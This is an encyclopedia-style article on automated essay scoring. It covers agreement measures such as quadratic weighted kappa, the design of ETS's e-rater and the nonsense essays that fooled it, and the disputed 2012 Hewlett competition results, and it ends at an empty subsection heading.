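# Automated scoring of essays and arguments by learned models

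## What a grader predicts and how its accuracy is measured

Automated essay scoring uses statistical models to mark written work. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, and testing agencies now use it on school and language examinations, where reading every script by hand is slow and expensive. *Cyborg Data* (2025) describes the aim as assigning grades that approximate hand-scoring. Similar models now rate the strength of arguments, and developers use them to supply the reward when training language models to write. A *grader* is any learned model that assigns a score or a ranking to an essay or an argument.

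Uto (2026) recounts in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* that early graders used regression on features that engineers chose by hand. From the 2010s, researchers turned to neural networks that learn their own features, often by fine-tuning a pretrained language model such as BERT on scored essays. More recently, they have prompted large language models to score essays with few or no scored examples. In the comparisons from 2023 to 2025 that Uto cites, fine-tuned models still tended to do better than prompted ones where scored essays were plentiful.

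All these graders predict human ratings. To fit a grader, a developer collects essays that people have already scored and adjusts the model until its outputs come close to those scores. Most developers minimise the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the outputs and the scores. This error is smallest when the model gives each essay the average rating received by essays with the same measured features. A prompted language model is not fitted in this way, but researchers still judge it by how well it reproduces people's scores. The rating against which they check a grader, usually an expert's, is called the *reference judgement*. Essay quality affects the procedure only through that rating, so if the raters favour tidy five-paragraph essays, a grader that also favours them will be measured as more accurate than one that does not.

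### Forms of judgement

Raters usually work from a *rubric*, written criteria that define each score. In *holistic* scoring they give one overall score. In *analytic* scoring they give separate scores for traits such as organisation, evidence or grammar. A holistic score is quick to give but doesn't show which traits led to it. It is also prone to the halo effect, in which the rater's impression of one characteristic affects their judgement of the whole essay (ETS, 2013). Analytic scores are more useful to a student who wants to know what to fix, but they require more ratings to be collected and checked.

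Raters can also skip the scale and say which of two essays is better. Turning such pairwise choices into scores takes a model, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each essay $i$ a score $s_i$ and assumes that a rater prefers essay $i$ to essay $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

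Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose raters prefer essay A to essay B in three of four comparisons, and B to C in three of four. The odds are 3 to 1 in both cases, so each gap in score is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The gap between A and C is then about 2.2. Even if nobody has compared A with C, the model predicts that raters will prefer A nine times in ten.

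Only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful, because adding ten to every score changes no probability. A score therefore cannot by itself distinguish a pass from a fail. The model also places all essays on a single scale, so no set of scores can reproduce raters' choices if they prefer A to B for its evidence, B to C for its style and C to A for its originality. A *reward model* is a grader trained on human preferences, and developers use its score to train a language model or to select its outputs. Reward models commonly use the same formula. A neural network computes $s_i$ from the text, and training widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected texts.

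### Reliability and validity

The *reliability* of a set of ratings is the extent to which raters agree with each other, or with themselves on another day. Their *validity* is the extent to which the scores measure what they are meant to measure. Reliability falls when raters are tired or careless, or when they apply their criteria inconsistently over time, a drift in standards that ETS also lists. Low reliability limits validity, because a score that is mostly noise measures very little. But ratings can be reliable without being valid, as when ten raters agree because they all mistake long words for good reasoning.

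In classical test theory, the standard theory of measurement error in testing, the score $X$ that a rater gives is the sum of a *true score* $T$ and a random error. $T$ is the average score that the whole population of raters would give, including the effect of any prejudice they share. The term "true score" can therefore be misleading, because it suggests the essay's real merit.

In the best-known guidelines for operational use, *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), Williamson, Xi and Breyer treat agreement with human scores as one kind of evidence among several. They also consider whether the scoring method suits the purpose of the test, whether its scores correlate with independent measures, whether they are consistent across tasks and test forms, and how they affect different groups of candidates. Agreement is by far the easiest of these to compute, which may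 be why the research literature reports little else.

### Correlation and quadratic weighted kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of essays on which the grader and a human give exactly the same score. It overstates a grader's accuracy when scores cluster around a few values. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) points out that giving every essay the most frequent score, regardless of content, can match the human score on 60% of essays or more.

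Pearson correlation asks whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. With $h$ for the human scores, $g$ for the grader's and $\sigma$ for a standard deviation,

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(h,g)}{\sigma_h\,\sigma_g}.$$

Correlation doesn't measure whether a grader's scores have the right level or spread, so a grader that marks everyone two points too low can still have a correlation of 1.

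Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) takes both into account, and it is the standard measure in essay scoring. *DSBench* (2024), a benchmark of data-science tasks, reproduces the definition from an essay-scoring contest. Count the essays that have human score $i$ and grader score $j$, and call that number $O_{ij}$. Work out the number $E_{ij}$ that would fall there if the two sets of scores were unrelated but each kept its own distribution. Weight each cell by the squared disagreement, $w_{ij} = (i-j)^2/(K-1)^2$, where $K$ is the number of score levels. Then

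$$\mathrm{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

The definition is awkward to reason with. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, blamed it for how little people understood about the measure, and derived a simpler equivalent. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of a software package for checking scoring engines, gives a compact form:

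$$\mathrm{QWK} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(h,g)}{\mathrm{var}_h + \mathrm{var}_g + (\bar h - \bar g)^2}.$$

The variances and covariance here divide by the number of essays, not by one less. The observed disagreement is the average of $(h-g)^2$, which equals $\mathrm{var}_h + \mathrm{var}_g + (\bar h-\bar g)^2 - 2\,\mathrm{cov}(h,g)$. For unrelated scores the covariance is zero, so the expected disagreement is the same expression without its last term. Subtracting the ratio of observed to expected disagreement from 1 gives the formula above. When the correlation is positive, QWK cannot exceed it, and equals it only when the two sets of scores have the same mean and spread.

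Suppose a human scores five essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the mean is 3 and the variance is 2. One grader scores every essay one point higher than the human does, and another gives scores closer to the middle.

| Grader | Its scores | Correlation | Exact agreement | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.80 |
| Compressed | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0.89 | 20% | 0.67 |

For the shifted grader, the variance and the covariance are both 2 and the means differ by 1, so QWK is 4/(2 + 2 + 1) = 0.80. For the compressed grader, the means are equal, the variance is 0.4 and the covariance is 0.8, so QWK is 1.6/2.4 = 0.67. Both graders stay within one point of the human on every essay. The shifted grader never matches the human score, but it has the higher QWK because it preserves all the differences between essays, while the compressed grader gives the second and fourth essays the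 same score.

Compression is the more common fault in practice, because a model that minimises squared error predicts averages, which vary less than the ratings behind them. Stretching the compressed grader's scores until their spread matches that of the human scores raises QWK from 0.67 to 0.89, the full value of the correlation. But the ranking of the essays does not change, and the second and fourth still tie. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that matching the mean and standard deviation of the human ratings in this way maximises QWK. A rise in QWK may therefore come from better calibration rather than better assessment of the essays.

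### The agreement ceiling

No grader can agree perfectly with ratings that contain random error. The *agreement ceiling* is the highest agreement a grader can be expected to reach, given how much human raters disagree. Researchers have often used the QWK between two human raters as this ceiling, but Uto shows that this value is too low.

His argument starts with the reliability of a single rater, $\rho_1$, which is the variance of the true scores as a share of the variance of that rater's scores. Most benchmarks use the average of two raters as the reference score. Averaging halves the error variance, so the average has a higher reliability, $\rho_Y$. A perfect grader, which always outputs the true score, would correlate with that average at $\sqrt{\rho_Y}$. A grader with as much random error as one human rater would correlate with it at $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_Y}$. Two human raters' scores correlate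 at only about $\rho_1$, because both contain the full error of a single rater.

Suppose the true scores have a variance of 3 and each rater adds error with a variance of 1. Then $\rho_1$ is 0.75 and $\rho_Y$ is 3/3.5, or 0.86. Two humans agree at 0.75, a grader as noisy as one human reaches 0.80, and a perfect grader reaches 0.93. These figures are invented, but they are close to the averages of 0.754, 0.805 and 0.926 that Uto found across the eight prompts, or essay questions, of the most widely used public dataset. A fine-tuned BERT model scored 0.752 on that dataset. A stronger model that learns by comparing pairs of essays has an earlier reported score of 0.817, measured against slightly different reference scores.

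Raters scored essays by English learners trait by trait. Two humans agreed at only 0.50, and BERT reached 0.54. A perfect grader could have reached at most 0.82.

A developer's claim that a grader agrees with humans better than humans agree with each other may therefore be true and still mean little. The grader is trained to predict an average of human ratings and tested against such an average, while each human rater is compared with another individual, who has quirks of their own. BERT's 0.54 is higher than the human figure of 0.50 but lower than the 0.58 that a grader as noisy as one rater would reach.

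Uto checked the ceiling on simulated scores, where the true score is known. With heavy rater noise, perfect predictions reached a QWK of 0.890 against a calculated ceiling of 0.901, while the simulated raters agreed with each other at 0.683. The derivation assumes that raters err independently. If they share a bias, Uto warns, the real ceiling may be lower, because averaging no longer cancels their errors. It is worse for validity if the shared bias follows something visible in the text, such as length, because a grader can learn the bias and thereby agree more with the raters.

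### Thresholds for operational use

Testing programmes need a rule for when a grader is good enough. The usual one comes from Williamson and colleagues, whose guidelines concern graders that work alongside human raters in high-stakes tests. Casabianca and colleagues report the three numbers now in wide use:

- QWK, or the correlation, between grader and human should be at least 0.70.
- QWK between grader and human should fall short of QWK between two humans by less than 0.10.
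- The standardised mean difference, which is the grader's mean minus the human mean, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores, should be smaller than 0.15.

The threshold is 0.70 because its square is about one half, so the model accounts for roughly half the variance in scores and the rest is error. Requiring half is only a convention.

The two graders in the table show that one measure is not enough. The shifted grader's QWK is well above 0.70, but its standardised mean difference is about 0.63, four times the limit. The compressed grader has no mean difference, but its QWK is below 0.70. A fixed threshold also does not account for how noisy the human ratings are. On the English learners' essays, a grader could match the human raters' own agreement of 0.50 and still be far below 0.70, largely because of noise in the ratings.

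A grader can also pass these checks and still predict true scores poorly. Casabianca and colleagues describe a test item with a QWK of 0.86 and a standardised mean difference of 0.01, both very good. Yet the grader's scores reduced the squared error in predicting the true score by only a quarter, compared with guessing the overall average for everybody. This statistic, the proportional reduction in mean squared error, accounts for noise in the human ratings, while QWK does not. To estimate it, a testing programme needs more than one human rating for some essays.

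### The case against relying on QWK alone

Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) argue in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* that the field has relied on QWK for over two decades despite repeated criticism. Using a public essay dataset and synthetic ones, they varied the number of essays, the balance between score classes and the range of the scale, and found conditions under which QWK became unstable or misleading.

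The table above shows the effect of size. If the compressed grader had given the last essay a 5 instead of a 4, its QWK would have risen from 0.67 to 0.80, which is above the operational threshold.

Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, worked out cases that show how the range and balance of scores affect QWK. If one rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 2, 1 and 3, QWK is 0.50. If both raters give the last essay a 4 instead, QWK rises to almost 0.79. The raters still agree and disagree on the same essays, but the same disagreement counts for less when the scores are more spread out.

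QWK also depends on how the two human scores are combined. On one essay prompt, a ridge regression, a simple linear model, reached a QWK of 0.66 when Doewes and colleagues averaged the raters' scores and 0.74, above the 0.70 threshold, when they added them. The sum is twice the average, and doubling every score leaves QWK unchanged, so the gain probably comes from avoiding rounding, which removes the half points from averages on a six-point scale.

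QWK gives its strangest results when nearly all essays get the same score. In another example, which Doewes and colleagues treat as a paradox, two raters score 1,000 essays, give nearly all of them a 9, and agree on 996, yet QWK is 0.49. The low figure is still informative, because almost any two raters would agree on the 9s, and these two mostly disagreed on the few essays that needed judgement.

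Albatarni and Elsayed point to variants of Gwet's AC2 as more reliable. AC2 has the same general form as kappa, $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the raters' weighted agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, but the two calculate $p_e$ differently. *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for evaluating question-answering systems, explains that kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own frequencies, whereas Gwet's term shrinks as one category comes to dominate. With quadratic weights on a scale from 5 to 9, AC2 for the thousand essays is 0.999.

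AC2 avoids this paradox, but when scores are badly unbalanced, a high AC2 does not show that a grader can tell good essays from bad ones, which is what a user most wants to know. Replacing one of the two raters with a grader that gives every essay a 9 without reading it makes QWK exactly 0, but AC2 is still 0.998. The better reading of Albatarni and Elsayed is that researchers should report other measures alongside QWK, and some have begun to do so. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) adds the share of scores within one point of each other, because both its human and its machine scores clustered around their averages. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) adds a measure of rank order and one of accuracy by score class, and argues that a fixed quadratic penalty may not match what the steps of a rubric mean. Papers could also easily print the full table of human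 against machine scores, which would quickly settle many of these doubts.

### When the score becomes the target

Every statistic so far describes essays whose writers were not trying to please the grader, and a grader can do well on such essays for poor reasons. Suppose that longer training essays tend to have higher ratings because students with more to say write more. Length is then a *shortcut feature*, a property that correlates with quality in the training essays but is not part of it. A grader that relies on length will agree well with the raters as long as students keep writing the same way. But if a student, or a program that rewrites drafts and keeps the highest-scoring version, starts writing to raise the grader's score, that score becomes a *proxy score*, a target that stands in for the reference judgement. Expanding an essay from 200 words to 400 may make room for a second reason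 and a reply to an objection, which raises both the proxy score and the expert's rating. Expanding it from 400 to 800 by saying everything twice raises only the proxy score, and the expert's rating soon starts to fall. *Over-optimisation* is raising a proxy score so far that the reference judgement stops rising or falls. Researchers have since fitted formulas to how this happens in experiments with reward models.

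## E-rater and the nonsense essays that scored well

Automated graders have relied on stand-ins for quality from the start. Ellis Page, an educational psychologist and former high-school English teacher, began work on the first grader, Project Essay Grade, in the mid-1960s. In a 1966 article, he separated the qualities a reader cares about, which he called *trins* (for intrinsic), from the measurable quantities that approximate them, which he called *proxes*. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, by the writing scholar Les Perelman (2020), quotes Page's example of diction. A computer could not judge whether a word was apt, but it could count the words in an essay that were not on a list of common ones, and Page expected students with better diction to use more uncommon words.

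Regression turns the proxes into a score. If $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the measured features of an essay, the predicted score is

$$\hat h = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k,$$

where the program fits the weights $b$ to human scores. Perelman compares the proxes to shelves of books in a house. They are a fair sign that the owner is well read, but anyone can buy books by the foot.

### How e-rater computes a score

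ETS, the American organisation that runs the GRE for graduate admissions and the TOEFL for learners of English, has used its own grader, e-rater, since 1999. The first version used more than 60 features. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a second version with ten, chosen so that users could understand what the score measured.

| Group | Features | What the program measures |
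|---|---|---|
| Errors | Grammar, usage, mechanics, style | Detected faults per word |
| Structure | Organisation, development | Parts of an essay present, and their average length |
| Word choice | Vocabulary, word length | Rarity of the words, and their average number of letters |
| Topic vocabulary | Two similarity measures | Overlap with the words of essays at each score level |

To find grammatical errors, the program counts pairs of adjacent words and parts of speech in a large body of edited text. It then searches the essay for pairs that occur much less often than those counts would predict. It adds one to the number of errors in each category, divides by the number of words and takes a logarithm. Because of the added one, an essay with no detected errors has a rate of 1 in 1,000 if it is 1,000 words long but 1 in 200 if it is 200 words long, so the longer essay counts as cleaner.

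A model trained on annotated essays labels stretches of text as introduction, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion. The organisation feature measures how far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph pattern with three supported main points, so a fourth main point earns no extra credit. The development feature is the average length of the labelled stretches. Attali and Burstein designed each feature to be relatively independent of essay length, but the number of stretches multiplied by their average length is roughly the length of the essay. The two features together therefore carry much of the information in a word count, and they generally had the largest weights.

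The topic features need more arithmetic. For each word $i$ and each score level $s$, the program computes

$$W_{is} = \frac{F_{is}}{\mathrm{Max}F_s}\,\log\frac{N}{N_i},$$

where $F_{is}$ is how often the word occurs in training essays at that level, $\mathrm{Max}F_s$ is the count for the commonest word there, $N$ is the number of training essays and $N_i$ is the number that contain the word. A word found in every essay gets a weight of zero. The program weights the words of the new essay in the same way and takes the cosine between the two lists, which is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions and 0 if the lists have no weighted words in common. One feature is the score level with the highest cosine, and the other is the cosine with the top level. On average these two features had only 15% of the total weight.

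E-rater puts the ten features on a common scale and takes their weighted average. It then rescales the result so that the mean and standard deviation match those of a single human rater on the training essays. Regression normally sets the weights, but experts can also choose them. Attali and Burstein applied one fixed set of weights to essays from ten school grades and tests, and agreement with human raters hardly changed. They note that agreement would generally have been higher if they had left the scores bunched around the middle, as regression does. They restored the spread because e-rater was meant to serve as a second rater alongside a human.

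### Agreement with human raters

The largest comparison covered 252 GRE prompts, with up to 3,000 essays on each, and 205,566 TOEFL essays. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) gives the average correlations of one human rater with a second human and with e-rater. The GRE's two writing tasks at that time were an issue task, in which candidates argued for their own view, and an argument task, in which they assessed the reasoning in a short passage.

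| Task | Second human | E-rater without topic vocabulary | E-rater with topic vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE argument | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| GRE issue | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| TOEFL independent essay | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

All the figures for e-rater are above the usual operational threshold of 0.70, and on two of the three tasks e-rater agreed with a human better than another human did. Attali and Burstein had written that this was theoretically impossible, because the reliability of the human ratings limits their correlation with anything else. But the correlation can be as high as the square root of the reliability, and for the issue task that limit is about 0.86. Uto's calculation of the agreement ceiling uses the same limit.

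None of the features behind the middle column depends on what the essay is about, yet on the argument task, which is supposed to test whether candidates can find faults in reasoning, its figure is within 0.03 of the human one. This may be because candidates who reason well also write longer and cleaner prose, or because raters with many essays to grade give credit for length and polish. The correlation is compatible with both explanations. Attali and Burstein themselves warn that a grader using only essay length would agree with humans almost as well as humans agree with each other, but would clearly not be valid.

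They therefore looked for better evidence among nearly 2,000 school students who had each written two essays. E-rater's scores for a student's two essays correlated at 0.59, about the same as the average of two human raters' scores (0.58). They then divided the correlation between e-rater's score on one essay and a human's score on the other by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which corrects for noise in both. The result was 0.97, and they concluded that e-rater and human raters measure virtually the same thing. This is good evidence about students writing in the ordinary way, but it reveals little about what happens when a student knows which features raise the score.

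E-rater's scores were a weaker guide than human scores to the quality of students' other writing. In an ETS study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students, which Wendler and Bridgeman also summarise, trained raters graded samples of the students' coursework. Those grades correlated at 0.31 with one human's scores on the GRE essays and at 0.24 with e-rater's. Combining the human's scores with e-rater's raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.33, while combining them with a second human's raised it to 0.38.

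### Writers who tried to fool it

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to write essays that e-rater would score wrongly. The 27 participants were students, linguistics professors, ETS assessment specialists and the coordinator of a university language centre. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it searched for. The researchers asked each participant for two essays on each of two GRE prompts, one that e-rater would overrate and one that it would underrate. Two trained readers scored the essays without knowing what each writer intended, and the researchers compared e-rater's score with the readers' average.

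E-rater overrated 26 of the 30 essays written to score higher than they deserved. Six of those scores were only half a point too high, which is within the normal disagreement between raters, but 20 were too high by a point or more, including three by at least three points on a six-point scale. Of the 24 essays written to score lower than they deserved, 10 did so, which is no better than guessing. It was evidently much easier to add what e-rater rewarded than to write well in ways it did not reward.

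On these essays, human readers agreed with each other far more often than e-rater agreed with them. In the same researchers' study of 1,700 students, two human raters were within one point of each other on 99% of essays, and e-rater was within one point of a human on 93%. On the essays written to deceive, the human figure fell to 92% and e-rater's to 65%. The readers' scores still correlated with each other at 0.82, but e-rater's correlated with theirs at only about 0.4. With 63 essays these figures are rough, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the small sample.

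The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. The next was to repeat a paragraph after rewording its first sentence, substituting a few words and reordering the remaining sentences. Other writers succeeded with faulty logic or rambling, as long as they used relevant words and complex sentences. ETS responded with filters that send an essay to human raters if it is highly repetitive or overlaps too little with the prompt. Such filters detect only surface faults, so they miss a bad argument in a fluent essay on the right topic. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might fail as the only scoring method in a high-stakes test.

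### The BABEL generator

In 2014 Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at MIT, and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language generator, or BABEL, to write nonsense essays for graders. They finished it in four weekly meetings, working largely from Attali and Burstein's account of the features. The program takes one to three keywords and returns about 500 words of gibberish. One essay, on theatre, begins, "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." Four graders gave BABEL's essays high scores.

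To test e-rater, Perelman paid to use ScoreItNow, ETS's online practice service for the GRE. He submitted 19 pairs of essays, with one essay in each pair for each writing task, and made the longer ones by shuffling together the paragraphs of two BABEL essays. No essay scored below 4 out of 6. Sixteen of the 38 received a 6, and 14 of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the service's limit of 1,000.

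E-rater's features explain why the essays scored well. BABEL's essays contain obvious grammatical mistakes, such as "a affirmation", but Perelman points out that e-rater misses many errors with articles and prepositions. It also divides the number of errors it finds by the number of words, which was nearly 1,000 in most of the top-scoring essays. Rare words and long words raise the two word-choice features. E-rater probably treats stock openings and many long paragraphs as signs of a well-developed structure. The keywords supply a little topic vocabulary, though this has little weight in the score. None of the ten features compares the claims in one sentence with those in the next, so e-rater doesn't lower an essay's score for being meaningless.

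Length seems to have mattered a lot. Perelman cites a report by Mark Shermis, a supporter of automated scoring, that several early graders gave the 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s. Fancy vocabulary may matter less on its own. In the same year as BABEL, ETS researchers replaced 5% of the words in essays with longer and rarer ones, and scores rose only modestly. Perelman objects that this changes just ten words in a 200-word essay, which is a fair point because BABEL uses long, rare words in nearly every sentence.

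ETS's main defence is that human raters remain part of the process. In 2005 it had already presented this arrangement as a compromise that would reduce its reliance on expensive readings and ease critics' concerns. The defence is strong against BABEL itself, because the practice service had no human rater. In the real GRE, a person would have read the essay on theatre and given it a very low score.

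Perelman accepts that no candidate could run BABEL in an examination room, but he claims that candidates can learn its techniques. They can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and test-preparation companies teach them to. TOEFL Resources' *A Few More e-rater Notes*, a post on a tutoring site, describes one such method. Teachers assume that an argument about health can support almost any position, so students learn a ready-made paragraph on health and fill a gap in its first sentence with the essay topic. Such a paragraph makes sense and contains few errors, and a human rater who sees it once may not recognise it as a template.

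In 2018 three ETS researchers, Aoife Cahill, Martin Chodorow and Michael Flor, described a detector that flags BABEL essays. Perelman dismissed it as solving a problem that did not exist, since it recognises the output of one program and would probably miss a student who used the same tricks. He was more interested in the scores a newer version of e-rater had given the flagged essays. By his account, BABEL's essays for the two GRE-style tasks now received 3s and 4s. About three-quarters of 20,000 essays received a 5 on a task he thought came from an examination for teachers, as did nearly all the essays on one he thought was a TOEFL task.

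The lower GRE scores are not evidence that e-rater had improved, because these essays were about half as long as the ones that earned 6s in 2014. The high scores on the test for English learners are probably due to scaling. E-rater matches its scores to human raters' scores on each test, so a long essay with few detected errors stands out most on a test where the typical essay is short and has many errors. Perelman was a committed opponent of automated scoring, and his guesses about which tests the essays came from may be wrong. But if his figures are right, the detector added a warning without stopping e-rater from giving nonsense essays high scores.

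### Gaps between national groups

ETS's own data may contain evidence of gaming by real candidates. In 2012, Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali of ETS compared human and e-rater scores by gender, ethnicity and country. Wendler and Bridgeman report that the two averages were almost identical for most groups. Essays from mainland China were the notable exception. On the GRE issue task, e-rater scored them 0.60 of a standard deviation higher than human raters did.

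Bridgeman and his colleagues offered coaching as one explanation. Schools in mainland China had students memorise large chunks of text to reproduce in the test. Human raters might mark such an essay down as slightly off topic, while e-rater would reward its clean grammar and good structure. Perelman thinks undetected errors may also inflate the scores of Mandarin speakers, because the classroom version of e-rater finds only about 40% of mistakes with articles such as "a" and "the". But Bridgeman's team found no such gap for Taiwan, where candidates speak the same language and presumably make similar mistakes. This makes coaching the more likely cause but doesn't prove it, since candidates from the two places may differ in other ways.

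Another ETS analysis, summarised by Wendler and Bridgeman, found that e-rater was too lenient on grammatical errors, overvalued long essays and occasionally undervalued content. Perelman also cites the 2012 comparison as showing the opposite gap for African American candidates, whose essays e-rater scored lower than human raters did. He links this to non-standard verb forms, which e-rater detects well.

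### How ETS combines e-rater with human raters

The gap for mainland China affected how ETS used e-rater in the GRE, where it had scored essays alongside human raters since 2008. Averaging the human and e-rater scores would have passed half of the gap on to candidates, so ETS's researchers recommended using e-rater's score as a *check score*, which is never part of the final score. One human rates the essay, and that score stands if e-rater's is close enough. Otherwise, a second human rates the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. If the two human scores differ by more than a point, a third human reads the essay. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater® Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports that this arrangement prevented the gaps from harming candidates' scores.

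The check-score rule still worked when e-rater was biased. In one phase of *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, ETS researchers deliberately biased e-rater as if they had trained it on weaker candidates. The check-score rule increased the need for further human readings by 5% to 8%, and the added bias brought the final writing scores closer to those from all-human scoring. A worse grader's scores differ from human scores more often, so more essays get a second reader.

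Gaming e-rater can still help a candidate slightly, because a human rater's mistakes in the candidate's favour are then less likely to be corrected than mistakes against them. Suppose an essay deserves a 3, but a coached candidate has pushed e-rater's score up to 4. If the human rater mistakenly gives it a 4, the scores agree and the essay keeps the 4. If the rater mistakenly gives it a 2, a second human reads the essay and will probably raise the score.

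ETS later gave e-rater a larger part in scoring. By March 2020, according to the ETS website as quoted by Perelman, a GRE essay's final score was the average of the human and e-rater scores if the two closely agreed. If they disagreed, a second human read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores. Perelman complains that e-rater therefore provides half of the score, which is true whenever the two scores are close. The effect on any one essay is limited, since averaging two scores that are half a point apart moves the result by only a quarter of a point. But averaging lets a small, consistent bias in e-rater affect final scores, which did not happen when its score was only a check, and padding or memorised text produces that kind of bias.

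ETS may have revised the rule again since 2020. E-rater has also contributed to TOEFL scores, according to the overview *Automated Essay Scoring with the E-rater System*. In Criterion, ETS's classroom product, it scores students' essays and comments on their errors without a human rater.

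## The 2012 essay-scoring competition and the graders trained on its data

Researchers outside the testing companies had few scored essays to work with until 2012, when the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, ran the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP). The organisers gathered 22,029 essays, on eight prompts, that school students in six states had written for state tests. Nine companies that sold scoring software, including ETS and Pearson, tried their graders on the essays. In a separate public contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, 154 teams competed for prize money.

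The states had marked the essays on different scales, and they had different rules for turning two readers' scores into one reference score.

| Set | Task | Range | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasive essay | 2–12 | Sum of two readers' scores |
| 2 | Persuasive essay | 1–6 for writing, 1–4 for language | First reader's score |
| 3, 4 | Comment on a literary passage | 0–3 | Higher of two readers' scores |
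| 5, 6 | Reading comprehension | 0–4 | Higher of two readers' scores |
| 7 | Story | 0–30 | Sum of two readers' scores |
| 8 | Story | 0–60 | Sum, with a third reader for some essays |

The organisers published 60% of the essays with their scores, for training, and divided the rest into two test sets. They ranked the Kaggle teams by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), calculated for each prompt and then averaged. The best result was 0.814 on the final test set.

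### The claim that machines matched human raters

In April 2012, Mark Shermis, an education professor at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner of Kaggle presented the companies' results. Their study, quoted in Education Week (2012), found automated scoring "capable of producing scores similar to human scores". It found this equally true of traditional essays and essays based on a source text. The claim was of immediate practical interest to two groups of states that were supporting the project and designing new tests for the Common Core curriculum standards.

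Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, a reprint of an article from 2013, argued that the data did not support the claim and asked the two men to consider retracting it. These are the QWK figures from the study, as he tabulated them:

| Set | Two readers | Companies' median | Companies' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.66–0.82 |
| 2, writing | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62–0.74 |
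| 2, language | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55–0.69 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.75 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.67–0.81 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.64–0.82 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65–0.81 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.84 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60–0.73 |

His main objection was that the two columns measure different things. Shermis and Hamner compared the human readers with each other, but they compared each company's scores with the reference score. On sets 3 to 6 the reference was the higher of the two readers' scores, so a program could learn to round up when an essay fell between two levels. A reader had no reason to do so, and the readers' average scores on these sets were 0.12 to 0.18 points below the reference average. (The published rules for sets 3 and 4 do not mention taking the higher score. Perelman inferred it from the training data.)

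Rounding up cannot explain the whole pattern, because the two readers agreed better than any company's grader on sets 3 and 4, where the rule applied. Perelman thought the sets with summed scores were fair to the readers, but by Uto's reasoning about the agreement ceiling, the sum of two readers' scores is easier to match than a single reader's score. The companies' median agreement was higher than the readers' on all three sets that used a sum.

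Only Set 2 allows a like-for-like comparison, because there the second reader and the companies' graders were all measured against the first reader. The second reader's QWK was higher than the best grader's on both scores, by 0.06 and 0.07. Set 2 is only one prompt, but it asked for a traditional persuasive essay, the kind of writing the study was supposed to be about.

Perelman also pointed out that on six of the nine scores, the readers agreed exactly with each other more often than any company's grader agreed with the reference score. This comparison is instead unfair to the graders. On set 1, the readers matched each other on 64% of essays and no grader matched the reference on more than 47%, but each reader chose among six levels while the graders had to choose among eleven.

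The study included no tests of statistical significance. With nine companies, nine scores and five measures, there were 405 comparisons, and some graders were bound to do well by luck. In 2013 Shermis told Inside Higher Ed that he had not run a regression analysis because the companies had let him test their software on the condition that he not do so. He said most of Perelman's criticisms did not add up and that the critics had done little research of their own. Not all of the study's critics opposed automated scoring. According to AEU NT's *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, a teachers' union paper on plans for Australia's national tests, an exhaustive analysis by Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang also refuted the claim that the graders had matched human reliability. Bennett held a research chair at ETS, one of the nine companies.

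### Short answers and the effect of length

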